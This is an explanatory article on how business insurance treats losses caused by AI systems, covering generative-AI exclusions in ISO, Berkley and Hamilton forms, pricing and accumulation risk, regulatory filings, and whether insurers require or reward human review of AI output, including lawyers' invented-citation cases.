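# AI Exclusions and Human Oversight Conditions in Business Insurance

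## How does business insurance work, and why does AI trouble it?

With business insurance, a company pays an insurer a set sum, the premium, and the insurer agrees to cover certain losses if they happen. Some policies cover harm to the company itself, such as a fire or a ransom demand. Others, called liability policies, pay when somebody else has a legal claim against the company, and usually pay for its lawyers as well. Insurers wrote most of the wording in these policies before companies began using AI systems for work. From 2024 some insurers started excluding AI losses from ordinary policies, and a smaller group started selling cover written for AI. Both groups have had to decide how much it matters whether a person checks what the AI does.

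### One AI agent, four policies

Suppose a firm that sells ovens to restaurants lets an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, rather than only producing text) answer customers by email and on its website. In one week, the agent quotes a $19,000 oven at $1,900, falsely tells a customer that a rival's ovens catch fire, and sends one restaurant's account details to another.

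The rival's lawsuit probably belongs under commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, the standard US business policy. Most American insurers start from a form called CG 00 01, drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Argo Group's *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020) describes it as the most widely used in the country. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage to others. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a list of offences that includes defamation, as InsuranceXDate summarises it. The 2007 edition, ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006), excludes statements that the firm published knowing they were false, and injury arising from an "electronic chatroom" that the firm hosted. The chatroom exclusion, which also names "bulletin boards", predates today's chatbots, but an insurer could try to apply it to them. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing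 in the age of AI*, an insurer's guide for corporate buyers, lists media liability cover as more likely to pay first for a defamatory chatbot, with general liability paying only sometimes.

The CGL policy is little use for the wrong price, because nobody was hurt, nothing broke, and Coverage B excludes injury from a wrong price in an advertisement. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, called professional indemnity in Britain, is a better fit. It covers claims that a firm performed its professional or technology services badly, and Chubb includes under it the case of an AI system whose incorrect instructions cost a customer money. But an E&O insurer may dispute whether quoting for an oven is a professional service. And if the firm honours the $1,900 price, it has lost margin rather than paid damages, and a liability policy may not cover that loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout,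 Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar real case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour the discount.

The leaked account details would probably fall under cyber insurance, which pays for losses from security failures and data breaches, including the cost of responding to them. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that cyber policies usually require a privacy or security failure, or something similar, before the insurer owes anything. If an outsider tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a message (prompt injection), the claim easily meets this condition. If the agent just attached the wrong file, the firm needs a policy that covers privacy failures without an attack.

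Directors and officers (D&O) insurance applies only if someone sues the firm's leaders. Shareholders might do so, for example, because the leaders put the agent to work without proper controls or boasted about what it could do. A single agent's failures could therefore involve four insurers. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* points out that cover usually depends on the legal claim brought, not on the technology behind it. Insurers are also narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a loss could end up covered by none of them.

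### What is inside a policy

The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the firm pays $10,000 of a $60,000 claim and the insurer pays $50,000. The CGL form has one limit for each occurrence and another, called the aggregate limit, for the whole policy year.

An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from coverage, as with the wrong prices above. A carve-back restores part of that coverage. For example, ISO's form excludes claims for infringing copyright, patents and trademarks, but the exclusion does not apply to copyright infringement in the firm's own advertisement. An endorsement is a separate document that broadens or narrows a standard policy. Insurers make most changes for AI by endorsement because attaching a page is far easier than rewriting the form.

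A condition of cover is something the policyholder must do before the insurer is obliged to pay. For example, the CGL form requires the firm to report an incident that may lead to a claim "as soon as practicable" and to cooperate with the investigation. A condition requiring an employee to approve every quote would leave a loss from an AI error covered as long as someone had approved the quote, whereas an exclusion for AI errors would remove cover however careful the firm had been.

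### How an insurer sets the price

Insurers start setting a premium from the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average cost. *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries (Werner and Modlin, 2016), states that premiums for a coming period should cover the insurer's expected losses and expenses and leave its target profit.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the oven seller. Each has a 2 per cent chance of a claim in a year, and the average claim costs $150,000, so the expected loss is $3,000 per firm. Handling claims adds $400, commissions and administration add $800, and the insurer adds $600 for uncertainty. It wants to keep 4 per cent of the premium as profit. The sum is then:

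($3,000 + $400 + $800 + $600) ÷ (1 − 0.04) = $5,000

All these figures are invented, but the $600 represents the real cost of holding capital so that the insurer can pay claims in a bad year. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021) counts this among the costs of transferring risk. The less predictable the losses, the more capital the insurer needs, even if the average loss stays the same. The 2 per cent estimate could also be wrong. If the true figure is 4 per cent, the expected loss is $6,000, and the insurer loses money on average on policies sold at $5,000.

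Customers create two further problems. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. The oven seller, for example, might have a clerk read the agent's quotes, then move the clerk to other work after buying insurance. Deductibles exist partly to discourage this by making the firm pay for part of each mistake.

Adverse selection happens when the customers most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of a claim, and half are careless, with a 3 per cent chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges every firm $5,000, though by the same calculation a careful firm should pay about $3,440. Some careful firms leave, and once they have all left, the insurer must charge each remaining firm about $6,560.

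An insurer might therefore care whether a person checks the AI's work. A check can catch an error before it becomes a claim, or stop a run of errors early. Checks may also help insurers tell careful firms from careless ones, and a promise to keep checking limits moral hazard. Checking also leaves evidence. Zhu argues that policies should treat approval records and system logs as part of the insurance agreement, because findings about what caused a loss and which insurer pays will often depend on them. But people get tired, and some approve whatever the machine produces. Trout and colleagues list overreliance by human operators among the ways AI agents fail. A check may or may not save more money than it costs.

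### Three things called human oversight

The answer also depends on what the person does. At the oven seller, human review would mean that an employee reads each quote before it goes out and has a chance to stop the $1,900 one. Human sign-off would mean that a named employee approves the quote and takes responsibility for it.

Monitoring with power to intervene is a looser arrangement, in which the agent sends quotes by itself while somebody watches and can switch it off. Some customers already have a wrong price by the time the watcher notices it, so monitoring can shorten a run of errors but seldom prevents the first one. Chubb's guide warns that AI systems act in milliseconds and that harm can spread before an organisation detects it or stops the system.

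In after-the-fact sampling, someone reads a share of the agent's completed work. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 quotes a day, five of them wrong, and a clerk reads 20 the next morning. The clerk has just under a 10 per cent chance of reading a wrong one each day. On average, the fault lasts ten or eleven days and produces more than fifty bad quotes before anyone finds it. That may be tolerable for prices, which the firm can sometimes correct, but later review can't undo the harm if the agent has already sent a restaurant's account details to a competitor.

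Underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and on what terms, do not always distinguish between these three arrangements. Trout and colleagues suggest asking applicants "How much human oversight is involved?", but a firm using any of the three could honestly answer "a lot". They also suggest asking whether the system recommends actions or executes them, which is more useful. Zhu more sharply separates tools whose important decisions wait for human approval from agents that carry out transactions themselves, and argues that autonomy should be a leading factor in the price because it affects both how often claims occur and how large they are. Zhu bases this argument on how the systems work rather than on past claims, because hardly any record of such claims exists.

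### Why AI is hard to price

The shortage of past claims is the most obvious difficulty. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price insurance for autonomous agents, builds its loss figures from scenarios because systematic claim histories do not yet exist. Trout and colleagues observe that a chatbot reproducing copyrighted text exposes a firm to much the same legal risk as an employee doing so, so older claims give insurers some idea of what a mistake costs. It is harder to estimate how often the mistakes happen. Insurers have worked with little data before. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, and a later study found that estimate to be of the right order of magnitude. That would not be accurate enough for the oven sellers' insurer, which loses its profit if its estimate is off by a factor of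 two.

AI systems also change faster than insurance policies, which typically run for a year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that coding agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months, an eightfold rise over a year. If a firm replaces its model in that time, or lets an agent that used to draft payments start making them, its clean record comes from a system it no longer runs.

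The same study also found an improvement in AI incidents relative to AI use, with its index of incidents per unit of use falling by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But the incident index mixes lawsuits with things like banned user accounts, so it is a poor stand-in for insurance claims, and the researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst single losses are growing, from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

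Insurers worry most about accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces many claims at once. If the agents at the 1,000 firms fail independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, usually between about 12 and 30, and pays around $3 million out of $5 million in premiums. If instead all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a fault that hits every firm, the expected loss is still $3,000 per firm. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $150 million, or thirty years of premiums, in the year of the fault.

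Real portfolios lie between these cases. According to figures Trout and colleagues cite, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. But many developers keep a second supplier ready, and Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk low or manageable for now. Claims can also accumulate within a single firm. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

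### Silent AI, and silent cyber before it

For years insurers carried AI risks without naming them. If a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, an AI loss falls under the general wording, and the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. The insurance industry calls this silent AI. The policyholder may have cover without paying extra, but the insurer may read the wording differently when a large claim arrives. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still under silent cover in March 2026. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.

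Insurers had already faced this problem with computer attacks. According to Lyons, they realised about twenty years ago that ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking and data losses nobody had planned for, so they added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. The change was slow. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) told insurers to find and reduce their unintended exposure. It suggested that they cover the risk openly and charge for it, exclude it, or cap it. Two years later, Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating ‘silent cyber’ in 2019* (2019) reported that the regulator was still telling insurers they had more to do.

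Separate cyber policies made it clearer which policy should cover a cyber loss, but they left much of the loss uninsured. Even for businesses with cyber insurance, it covers only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach, according to figures in Trout and colleagues. Insurers are acting sooner on AI than they did on cyber risk. In January 2026, ISO gave American insurers optional endorsements to exclude generative AI from the CGL policy.

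## What do the AI exclusions exclude, and how far have they spread?

AI exclusions existed before ISO wrote its own. W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, has a much broader one than ISO's, form PC 51380, dated June 2024, and Hamilton Insurance Group has its own version. The exclusions differ in which policies they change and how broadly they define AI. None of them makes cover depend on whether a person checked the AI's work.

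To see what each exclusion does, suppose the oven seller has an AI system write the installation manual for a new oven. The manual tells fitters to leave a gap of 2 centimetres behind the oven, when the safe gap is 20. A restaurant follows the manual, the wall catches fire, and the fire injures a cook. The restaurant and the cook both sue the seller. In one version, the seller sends the manual out unread, and in the other, a qualified engineer reads it, misses the mistake and signs it off. Assume each policy would pay if it had no AI exclusion.

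### The three ISO forms

PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication, prints the ISO forms in full. CG 40 47 adds one sentence to Coverage A and one to Coverage B, so that the policy no longer pays for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 changes only Coverage B, so it excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for businesses that insure their products and finished work under a separate part of the policy, and it excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

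The oven fire caused both kinds of harm, so an insurer can refuse the claim under CG 40 47. CG 35 08 has the same effect if the firm insures its products separately, because ISO's standard wording treats a product's instructions as part of the product. CG 40 48 leaves the fire covered. It would apply if the manual also contained a false claim that a rival's ovens overheat, since defamation falls under Coverage B.

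All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk, ISO's parent company, based this definition on ones from government bodies and the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

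The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the firm uses it. A chatbot that only sorts emails still counts as generative AI because it can write text. The word "responses" is also vague. The vision system in Lyons's example, which passes a whole run of defective goods, does not look much like generative AI, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

The forms also apply to other companies' use of AI. Read literally, they exclude the fire even if the factory that makes the ovens wrote the manual with AI and the seller only put it in the box. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports the same gap in AI exclusions more generally. Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' regulatory filings, found that the definitions do not separate a firm's internal tools from outside services, and it predicts that insurers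 will apply the exclusions broadly when claims arrive.

### What "arising out of" adds

If the exclusion applied only to injuries "caused by" generative AI, the oven seller in the case of the approved manual could reasonably argue that the engineer's negligence caused the fire, because her job was to catch the mistake and she missed it. "Arising out of" leaves much less room for this argument. American courts often take the phrase to require only some causal connection, so one injury can arise out of several things, including some that were not its main cause. Under that reading, the fire arose out of both the AI's wrong number and the engineer's failure to catch it.

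An AI exclusion could apply even if AI did only a small part of the work. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If a later claim arises from that estimate, the exclusion could apply. This is a likely case, since estimating was the most common use of AI in a survey of more than 1,000 contracting industry leaders.

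However, Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written from the policyholder's side, points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have refused to apply phrases like this one to every remote connection. Courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If the engineer had copied the 2-centimetre gap from an old manual herself and used the AI only to tidy her grammar, the fire would still have happened and the insurer would have a weak case.

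ISO introduced exclusions for assault and human trafficking at the same time as the AI exclusions, and both separately exclude negligence in hiring, training, supervising and monitoring the person responsible. The AI forms have no such list, so a policyholder's lawyer could also argue that ISO knew how to exclude bad supervision and chose not to do it for AI. I would not expect this argument to carry much weight, because those lists are about supervising people, and a court that reads "arising out of" broadly would not need a list to exclude a careless check.

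### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, and Hamilton's

Berkley wrote its exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (fiduciary policies cover claims about how a company runs its staff benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints the full text. The exclusion removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity".

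The definition of AI is also much wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Spam filters and the software banks use to score loan applications probably qualify. Policyholder Pulse notes that many companies relied on this kind of machine assistance for years before generative AI. Hunton's lawyers complain that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply the definition mostly cannot tell what happens inside a given system.

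Berkley's form also excludes claims about AI oversight. These are claims that the policyholder failed to detect content that someone else made with AI, had inadequate or no AI policies, procedures or training, or breached a legal duty to detect or contain AI. The form also excludes demands from anyone, including a regulator, that the company monitor its AI risks.

If the restaurant's lawyers argue that the oven seller should have had two engineers read every AI-written manual, Berkley can refuse the claim because it alleges deficient procedures. If a freelance writer produced the manual with AI and the engineer never realised, Berkley can refuse the claim as a failure to detect AI content. The D&O version of the form also excludes claims by shareholders who sue the directors for having no AI policy.

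A company could lose cover under this form without using AI. One part excludes claims over what the company said about AI, including its assessment of threats from competitors. Directors who wrongly told investors that AI-using rivals posed no danger would have no cover for the resulting lawsuit. The form also applies to "alleged" use. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a plaintiff therefore only has to assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. An engineer who wrote the whole manual herself could lose cover if the restaurant's lawyers wrongly alleged that she had used AI.

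Hamilton's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to generative AI, which it defines as systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to prompts, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. But its linking phrase is broader than Berkley's. According to Policyholder Pulse, Hamilton has excluded claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, which might not require the AI to have contributed to the loss. *Policyholder Playbook*, the law firm Haynes Boone's blog, quotes very similar wording from an actual policy. That version applies only to use "by the insured", so a manual that the factory wrote with AI might remain covered.

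### Whether the engineer's check changes the answer

Applied literally, the wordings give these results:

| Exclusion | Manual sent out unread | Manual approved by an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Fire excluded | Fire excluded, though the firm can argue that the engineer's mistake was a separate cause |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Fire covered; a false statement about a rival excluded | No change |
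| ISO CG 35 08 | Fire excluded | Fire excluded, with the same argument about the engineer |
| Berkley | Excluded | Excluded, along with any claim that the checking was inadequate |
| Hamilton | Excluded | Excluded |

The engineer's check makes a fire less likely, but it does little to restore cover after one. Under the ISO forms, cover depends mainly on where the mistake came from. The firm can argue that the fire arose out of the engineer's work if she threw away the AI's draft and wrote her own, but it can't easily argue this if she read the draft and approved it unchanged.

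Records of the check could therefore help either side. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. The engineer's own calculations might show that she arrived at the wrong gap without the AI, which would help the firm. A log showing that she approved the AI's draft without edits would give the insurer much of the proof it needs.

Policyholders can try to change the wording before they buy. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, advice to policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, suggests deleting phrases like "arising out of" and adding exceptions for incidental AI use and ordinary negligence. The negligence exception would probably restore cover for the engineer's mistake. Some policyholders may also negotiate an exception for supervised use, but the standard wordings have none.

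### Filed, approved and attached

Most American insurers have to file the wording of a new exclusion with state regulators before they can use it. If the regulators approve it or raise no objection, an underwriter then decides whether to attach it to a particular customer's policy. Most published figures count filings, so they are a poor guide to how many customers have lost cover.

In May 2025, Hunton's lawyers described Berkley's exclusion as new. Rosanes reports that ISO published six AI forms that July and that insurers began filing them a month later. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 of them in force.

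In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeated the figure of 2,369. The headline is misleading because the figure counts state filing records, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 49 states can create 49 records without changing any policy, though one record could also apply to thousands of policies. The count also includes other kinds of insurance, such as E&O.

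Several of the largest insurers have filed for AI exclusions. Rosanes reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had done so by April 2026, using either the ISO forms or their own equivalents. CSIS adds Great American, Tokio Marine and Fairfax, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026. In Insuraviews's data for January to 21 April, seven insurers made over 60 per cent of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 per cent.

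Some insurers may never use the exclusions they filed. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims from it would probably increase, but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Big "I" calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may want the option ready for its riskiest customers, or may file early because approval takes longer in some states than in others.

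State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to drop AI coverage, according to CSIS's account of The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026). PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

Insuraviews found a much lower approval rate, just over 41 per cent, but a rejection rate below 1 per cent. The remaining filings were presumably still pending or had no recorded decision. Regulators therefore approved more than 97 per cent of the filings they had clearly decided. The two sources also looked at different sets of filings, so their figures need not conflict. Regulators who objected usually did so because the wording was too broad, the definition of generative AI was poor or missing, the insurer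 disclaimed its duty to defend the policyholder, or the exclusion conflicted with new state AI laws.

In "file-and-use" states, approval may also mean only that the regulator did not reject the form in time. But filing counts can miss surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks and are largely exempt from filing their forms. Big “I” reports that some of these insurers were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect.

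There is much less evidence about actual policies. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* reports that John Farley of the broker Gallagher said in April 2026 that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO forms. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies. Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately, but that does not seem to have happened.

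Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most policies last a year, so almost all will have come up for renewal by the end of 2026, giving insurers plenty of chances to attach the forms. Some policies certainly have AI exclusions, but the share is unknown.

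Customers may lose the top layer of their cover first. About 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews's data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the main policy. Suppose the oven fire costs $3 million, and the firm has a $1 million general liability policy with no AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy that has one. The main policy pays $1 million, the umbrella insurer refuses to pay, and the firm owes the remaining $2 million.

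### Why insurers exclude AI, and the case against

Accumulation risk and the shortage of past claims make insurers wary of AI. The losses on record don't help much because they vary so widely. CSIS's examples range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. In Britain, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Underwriters collected little information on AI use and often could not tell whether a customer used AI. In the United States, general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, according to a February 2026 statement by Lockton Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers.

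The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which benefits from demand for AI cover. Many of these are copyright or patent cases against AI developers, so the figure overstates the risk to a business that only uses a chatbot.

Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who cannot remove a risk that the premium does not cover might refuse the customer altogether. That is a fair point if the alternative is no policy, but the forms exclude far more than accumulation risk. The bad oven manual, for example, is one firm's mistake, and insurers have long paid for wrong instructions that people wrote. Exclusions also do nothing to fix the lack of data, since an insurer that pays no AI claims learns little about what they cost.

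Lawyers for policyholders object that the wording could leave the policy covering very little. Policyholder Pulse argues that as AI enters marketing, customer service, logistics and hiring, almost any claim will have some connection to it. Courts have often refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes the cover the customer paid for.

The oven seller would struggle to win with this argument today, because its general liability policy would still pay if a customer tripped over a cable in the showroom. The argument is stronger for a software company with Berkley's exclusion on its E&O policy. That exclusion applies to any product or service "incorporating" AI, so a company that sells only AI tools could have almost no cover for its main business. The argument will also get stronger for ordinary firms if AI becomes part of nearly everything they do.

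The ISO forms remove some of the AI cover that businesses still had. A 2025 report from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Cover was available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for another 9, according to CSIS. The available cover included injury and property damage from defective AI, under general and product liability policies. CG 40 47 removes that cover from a general liability policy.

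Policyholders can also argue that an insurer generally has to defend the whole of a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI complaints. Suppose a rival sues the oven seller over the false statement in the manual and over a different story that a salesman invented about the rival's ovens at a trade fair. The insurer may have to pay for the whole defence, even if the policy includes CG 40 47.

Older policies may also still pay. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes later, so a 2025 policy would normally cover a fire in 2025. An insurer might reply that general liability insurance was never meant to cover AI. PropertyCasualty360 says the same of the ISO policy, but it also says that attaching the new forms will generally reduce coverage, which a policyholder could use as evidence that the older policy covered AI.

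Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading court case on how to interpret AI exclusions. In December, Lyons still described the coverage disputes as yet to come. McMullin expects the first ones to involve E&O and D&O policies. She also thinks some insurers will avoid broad exclusions because they could lose customers, and others will cover AI for an extra premium.

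## Do insurers require human review, or charge less for it?

Very few existing policies seem to require human review of AI output, and no insurer publicly offers a discount for it. Insurers do advise customers to have someone check AI output, and more of them now ask about this when a firm applies for cover.

An insurer's advice to have people review AI output doesn't bind the insurer or the customer. An answer about human review on an application form can affect whether the insurer offers a policy and at what price. If a policy has an AI exclusion with an exception for supervised use (a "carve-back"), whether the insurer pays a claim depends on supervision of the work. A written condition of cover requiring supervision could have the same effect even in a policy without an AI exclusion. There is less evidence for each of these practices than for the one before it, and most public information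 about carve-backs and conditions comes from brokers and lawyers.

### What insurers advise

Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* lists ten controls from Michael Phillips, head of cyber portfolio underwriting at the insurer Coalition. "Human-in-the-loop oversight" comes first, before access controls, model monitoring and staff training. Phillips offered the list to companies that want to reduce their AI risk, and did not describe any of the controls as a requirement for buying a policy.

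"Human in the loop" can mean that a person reads every output before it goes out, or only that a person could step in. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, insurers look for audit trails and for a person who can override a model's decision if the model begins to drift, which is monitoring with the power to intervene rather than review of every output.

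The Lloyd's Market Association points out in its analysis of the 2025 survey of Lloyd's underwriters that customers cannot get the full benefit of AI if people must constantly oversee the output. However, in the association's separate *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026), which covered Lloyd's firms' own use of AI, more than 60 per cent of respondents enforced human review of AI outputs and decisions.

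### What the application forms ask

AmTrust's *Lawyers Professional Liability Application*, dated May 2023, contains one question about AI. In a checklist of office procedures, the law firm ticks a box if it lets staff use AI software to draft documents, and attaches a description. AmTrust does not ask whether a lawyer reads the drafts, although the same checklist has a box for firms where conflicts of interest need management approval.

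A firm might state in its insurance application that a partner reads every AI draft. The application becomes part of the policy, so a false statement could put the firm's cover at risk.

Philadelphia Indemnity has asked applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The answer helps an underwriter identify companies that sell AI, but it would not identify a law firm that uses AI for every brief and sells only legal advice.

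Insurers have been adding questions about AI faster than they revise their forms. Eileen Garczynski of the broker EPIC says many underwriters already ask law firms supplemental questions to see whether they understand the risks of AI and are addressing them (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). But in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Sean Burke, a senior broker at Jencap, describes the usual inquiry as largely "check-the-box."

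British insurers seem to ask at least as much. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, that the insurer's 2026 renewal form had a surprising number of questions about AI, covering the firm's policies, its risk plans and how staff were using the tools. Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton said insurers want to see "the human element of verification". He also said they were still gathering facts and mainly wanted to know whether a firm had a risk policy at all, rather than what was in it.

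A firm could have such a policy and still check very little. In a poll at a Law Society conference that week, 14 per cent of voters described AI as "allowed but largely unmanaged". When people at a different session were asked who was accountable for managing AI use, almost half said individual fee-earners, and only 24 per cent named the supervising or managing partner. Arjun Rohilla of the broker Paragon said insurers would find the results "frightening". A ban may not reassure insurers either, because staff may use the tools anyway, without safeguards.

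More precise questions exist, but so far they are mostly suggestions. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* (2025) announced a set of example questions for underwriters. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who summarised the underlying report, write that underwriters are beginning to request evidence on staff training, acceptable use and human-in-the-loop protocols. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests the most direct question, which is whether an insured firm has protocols for human review of all AI-generated legal work before it goes to a court or client.

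For D&O insurance, oversight usually means supervision by the board rather than human review of AI outputs. In a July 2026 checklist, Chubb tells buyers to ask what level of board oversight and governance evidence "improves underwriting outcomes". The question implies that good evidence can help, but Chubb sets no standard. Even monthly board discussions of AI don't ensure that anyone reads what the company's chatbot sends to customers.

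General liability insurers have shown the least interest in human review. Lockton Re reported that they do not model or price AI risks, and the ISO exclusions let them stop covering generative AI losses without finding out how a customer checks its work.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The best evidence on unchecked AI work comes from legal filings, because courts publish lawyers' mistakes. A chatbot invents a case that supports the lawyer's argument, the lawyer cites it in a filing, and the judge or the other side cannot find it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited several invented cases. In spring 2026, the global firm Sullivan & Cromwell came under scrutiny for a filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations. Anyone with a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, so human review should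 be unusually good at catching these errors.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. Insurance Insider US, a trade publication, reported a figure from the database in May 2026, alongside a count by the AI insurance seller Testudo. Langham (2026) took figures from the database again in July for *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, and Vaquill AI, a legal data company, did so in October.

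| Count | Date | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, in Insurance Insider US | May 2026 | Decisions since June 2023 where lawyers faced accusations of using invented AI content | Over 370 |
| Testudo, in Insurance Insider US | May 2026 | US incidents where a lawyer received a sanction or discipline for it | 720 |
| Charlotin, in Langham | July 2026 | All US instances, including people without lawyers | 1,240 |
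| Charlotin, in Vaquill AI | October 2026 | US entries involving a lawyer | 587 |

Testudo's count in May was larger than Charlotin's in October, even though Testudo describes a narrower category. Charlotin's database lists a professional sanction for only 116 of its 587 lawyer entries. The two trackers must define or collect incidents differently.

Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little over twice the 2025 figure. A survey that Snape cites found that the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31 to 69 per cent over roughly the same time. So lawyers who use AI may be making these mistakes about as often as before, although the survey does not measure how much each person uses the tools.

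Involving more people does not guarantee that anyone checks the AI's output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), in which lawyers based a brief on an AI outline that contained invented citations and quotations. They had used Google Gemini and two legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw. The court ordered two law firms to pay a total of $31,100.

Very few of these incidents necessarily cost an insurer much. The median dollar figure in the entries for American lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, and malpractice policies may exclude fines and sanctions. Insurers face more exposure when a client loses a case or pays more to settle it, then sues the lawyer.

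Seven of the 13 malpractice insurers EPIC surveyed reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Garczynski says that in earlier years underwriters worried about AI but weren't seeing claims. The published results do not show how many claims there were or what they cost.

Insurers could require lawyers to look up every citation. The check takes little effort and would leave a record, but there is no public sign of a malpractice policy with that condition. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that most E&O policies still do not mention AI, though they had seen some sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more. One broker said insurers were wary of damaging long relationships with customers. Competition may also matter, because Garczynski describes plenty of insurers willing to cover lawyers.

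Lawyers also have a professional duty to check their filings, whatever the policy requires. That duty helps determine who is liable. Testudo says clients who sue for negligence do not name the companies that sell legal AI tools, because those companies pass liability to the law firm, which reviews the output before anyone else relies on it. Gallagher's *AI in the Practice* says the supervising partner who signs off carries the liability.

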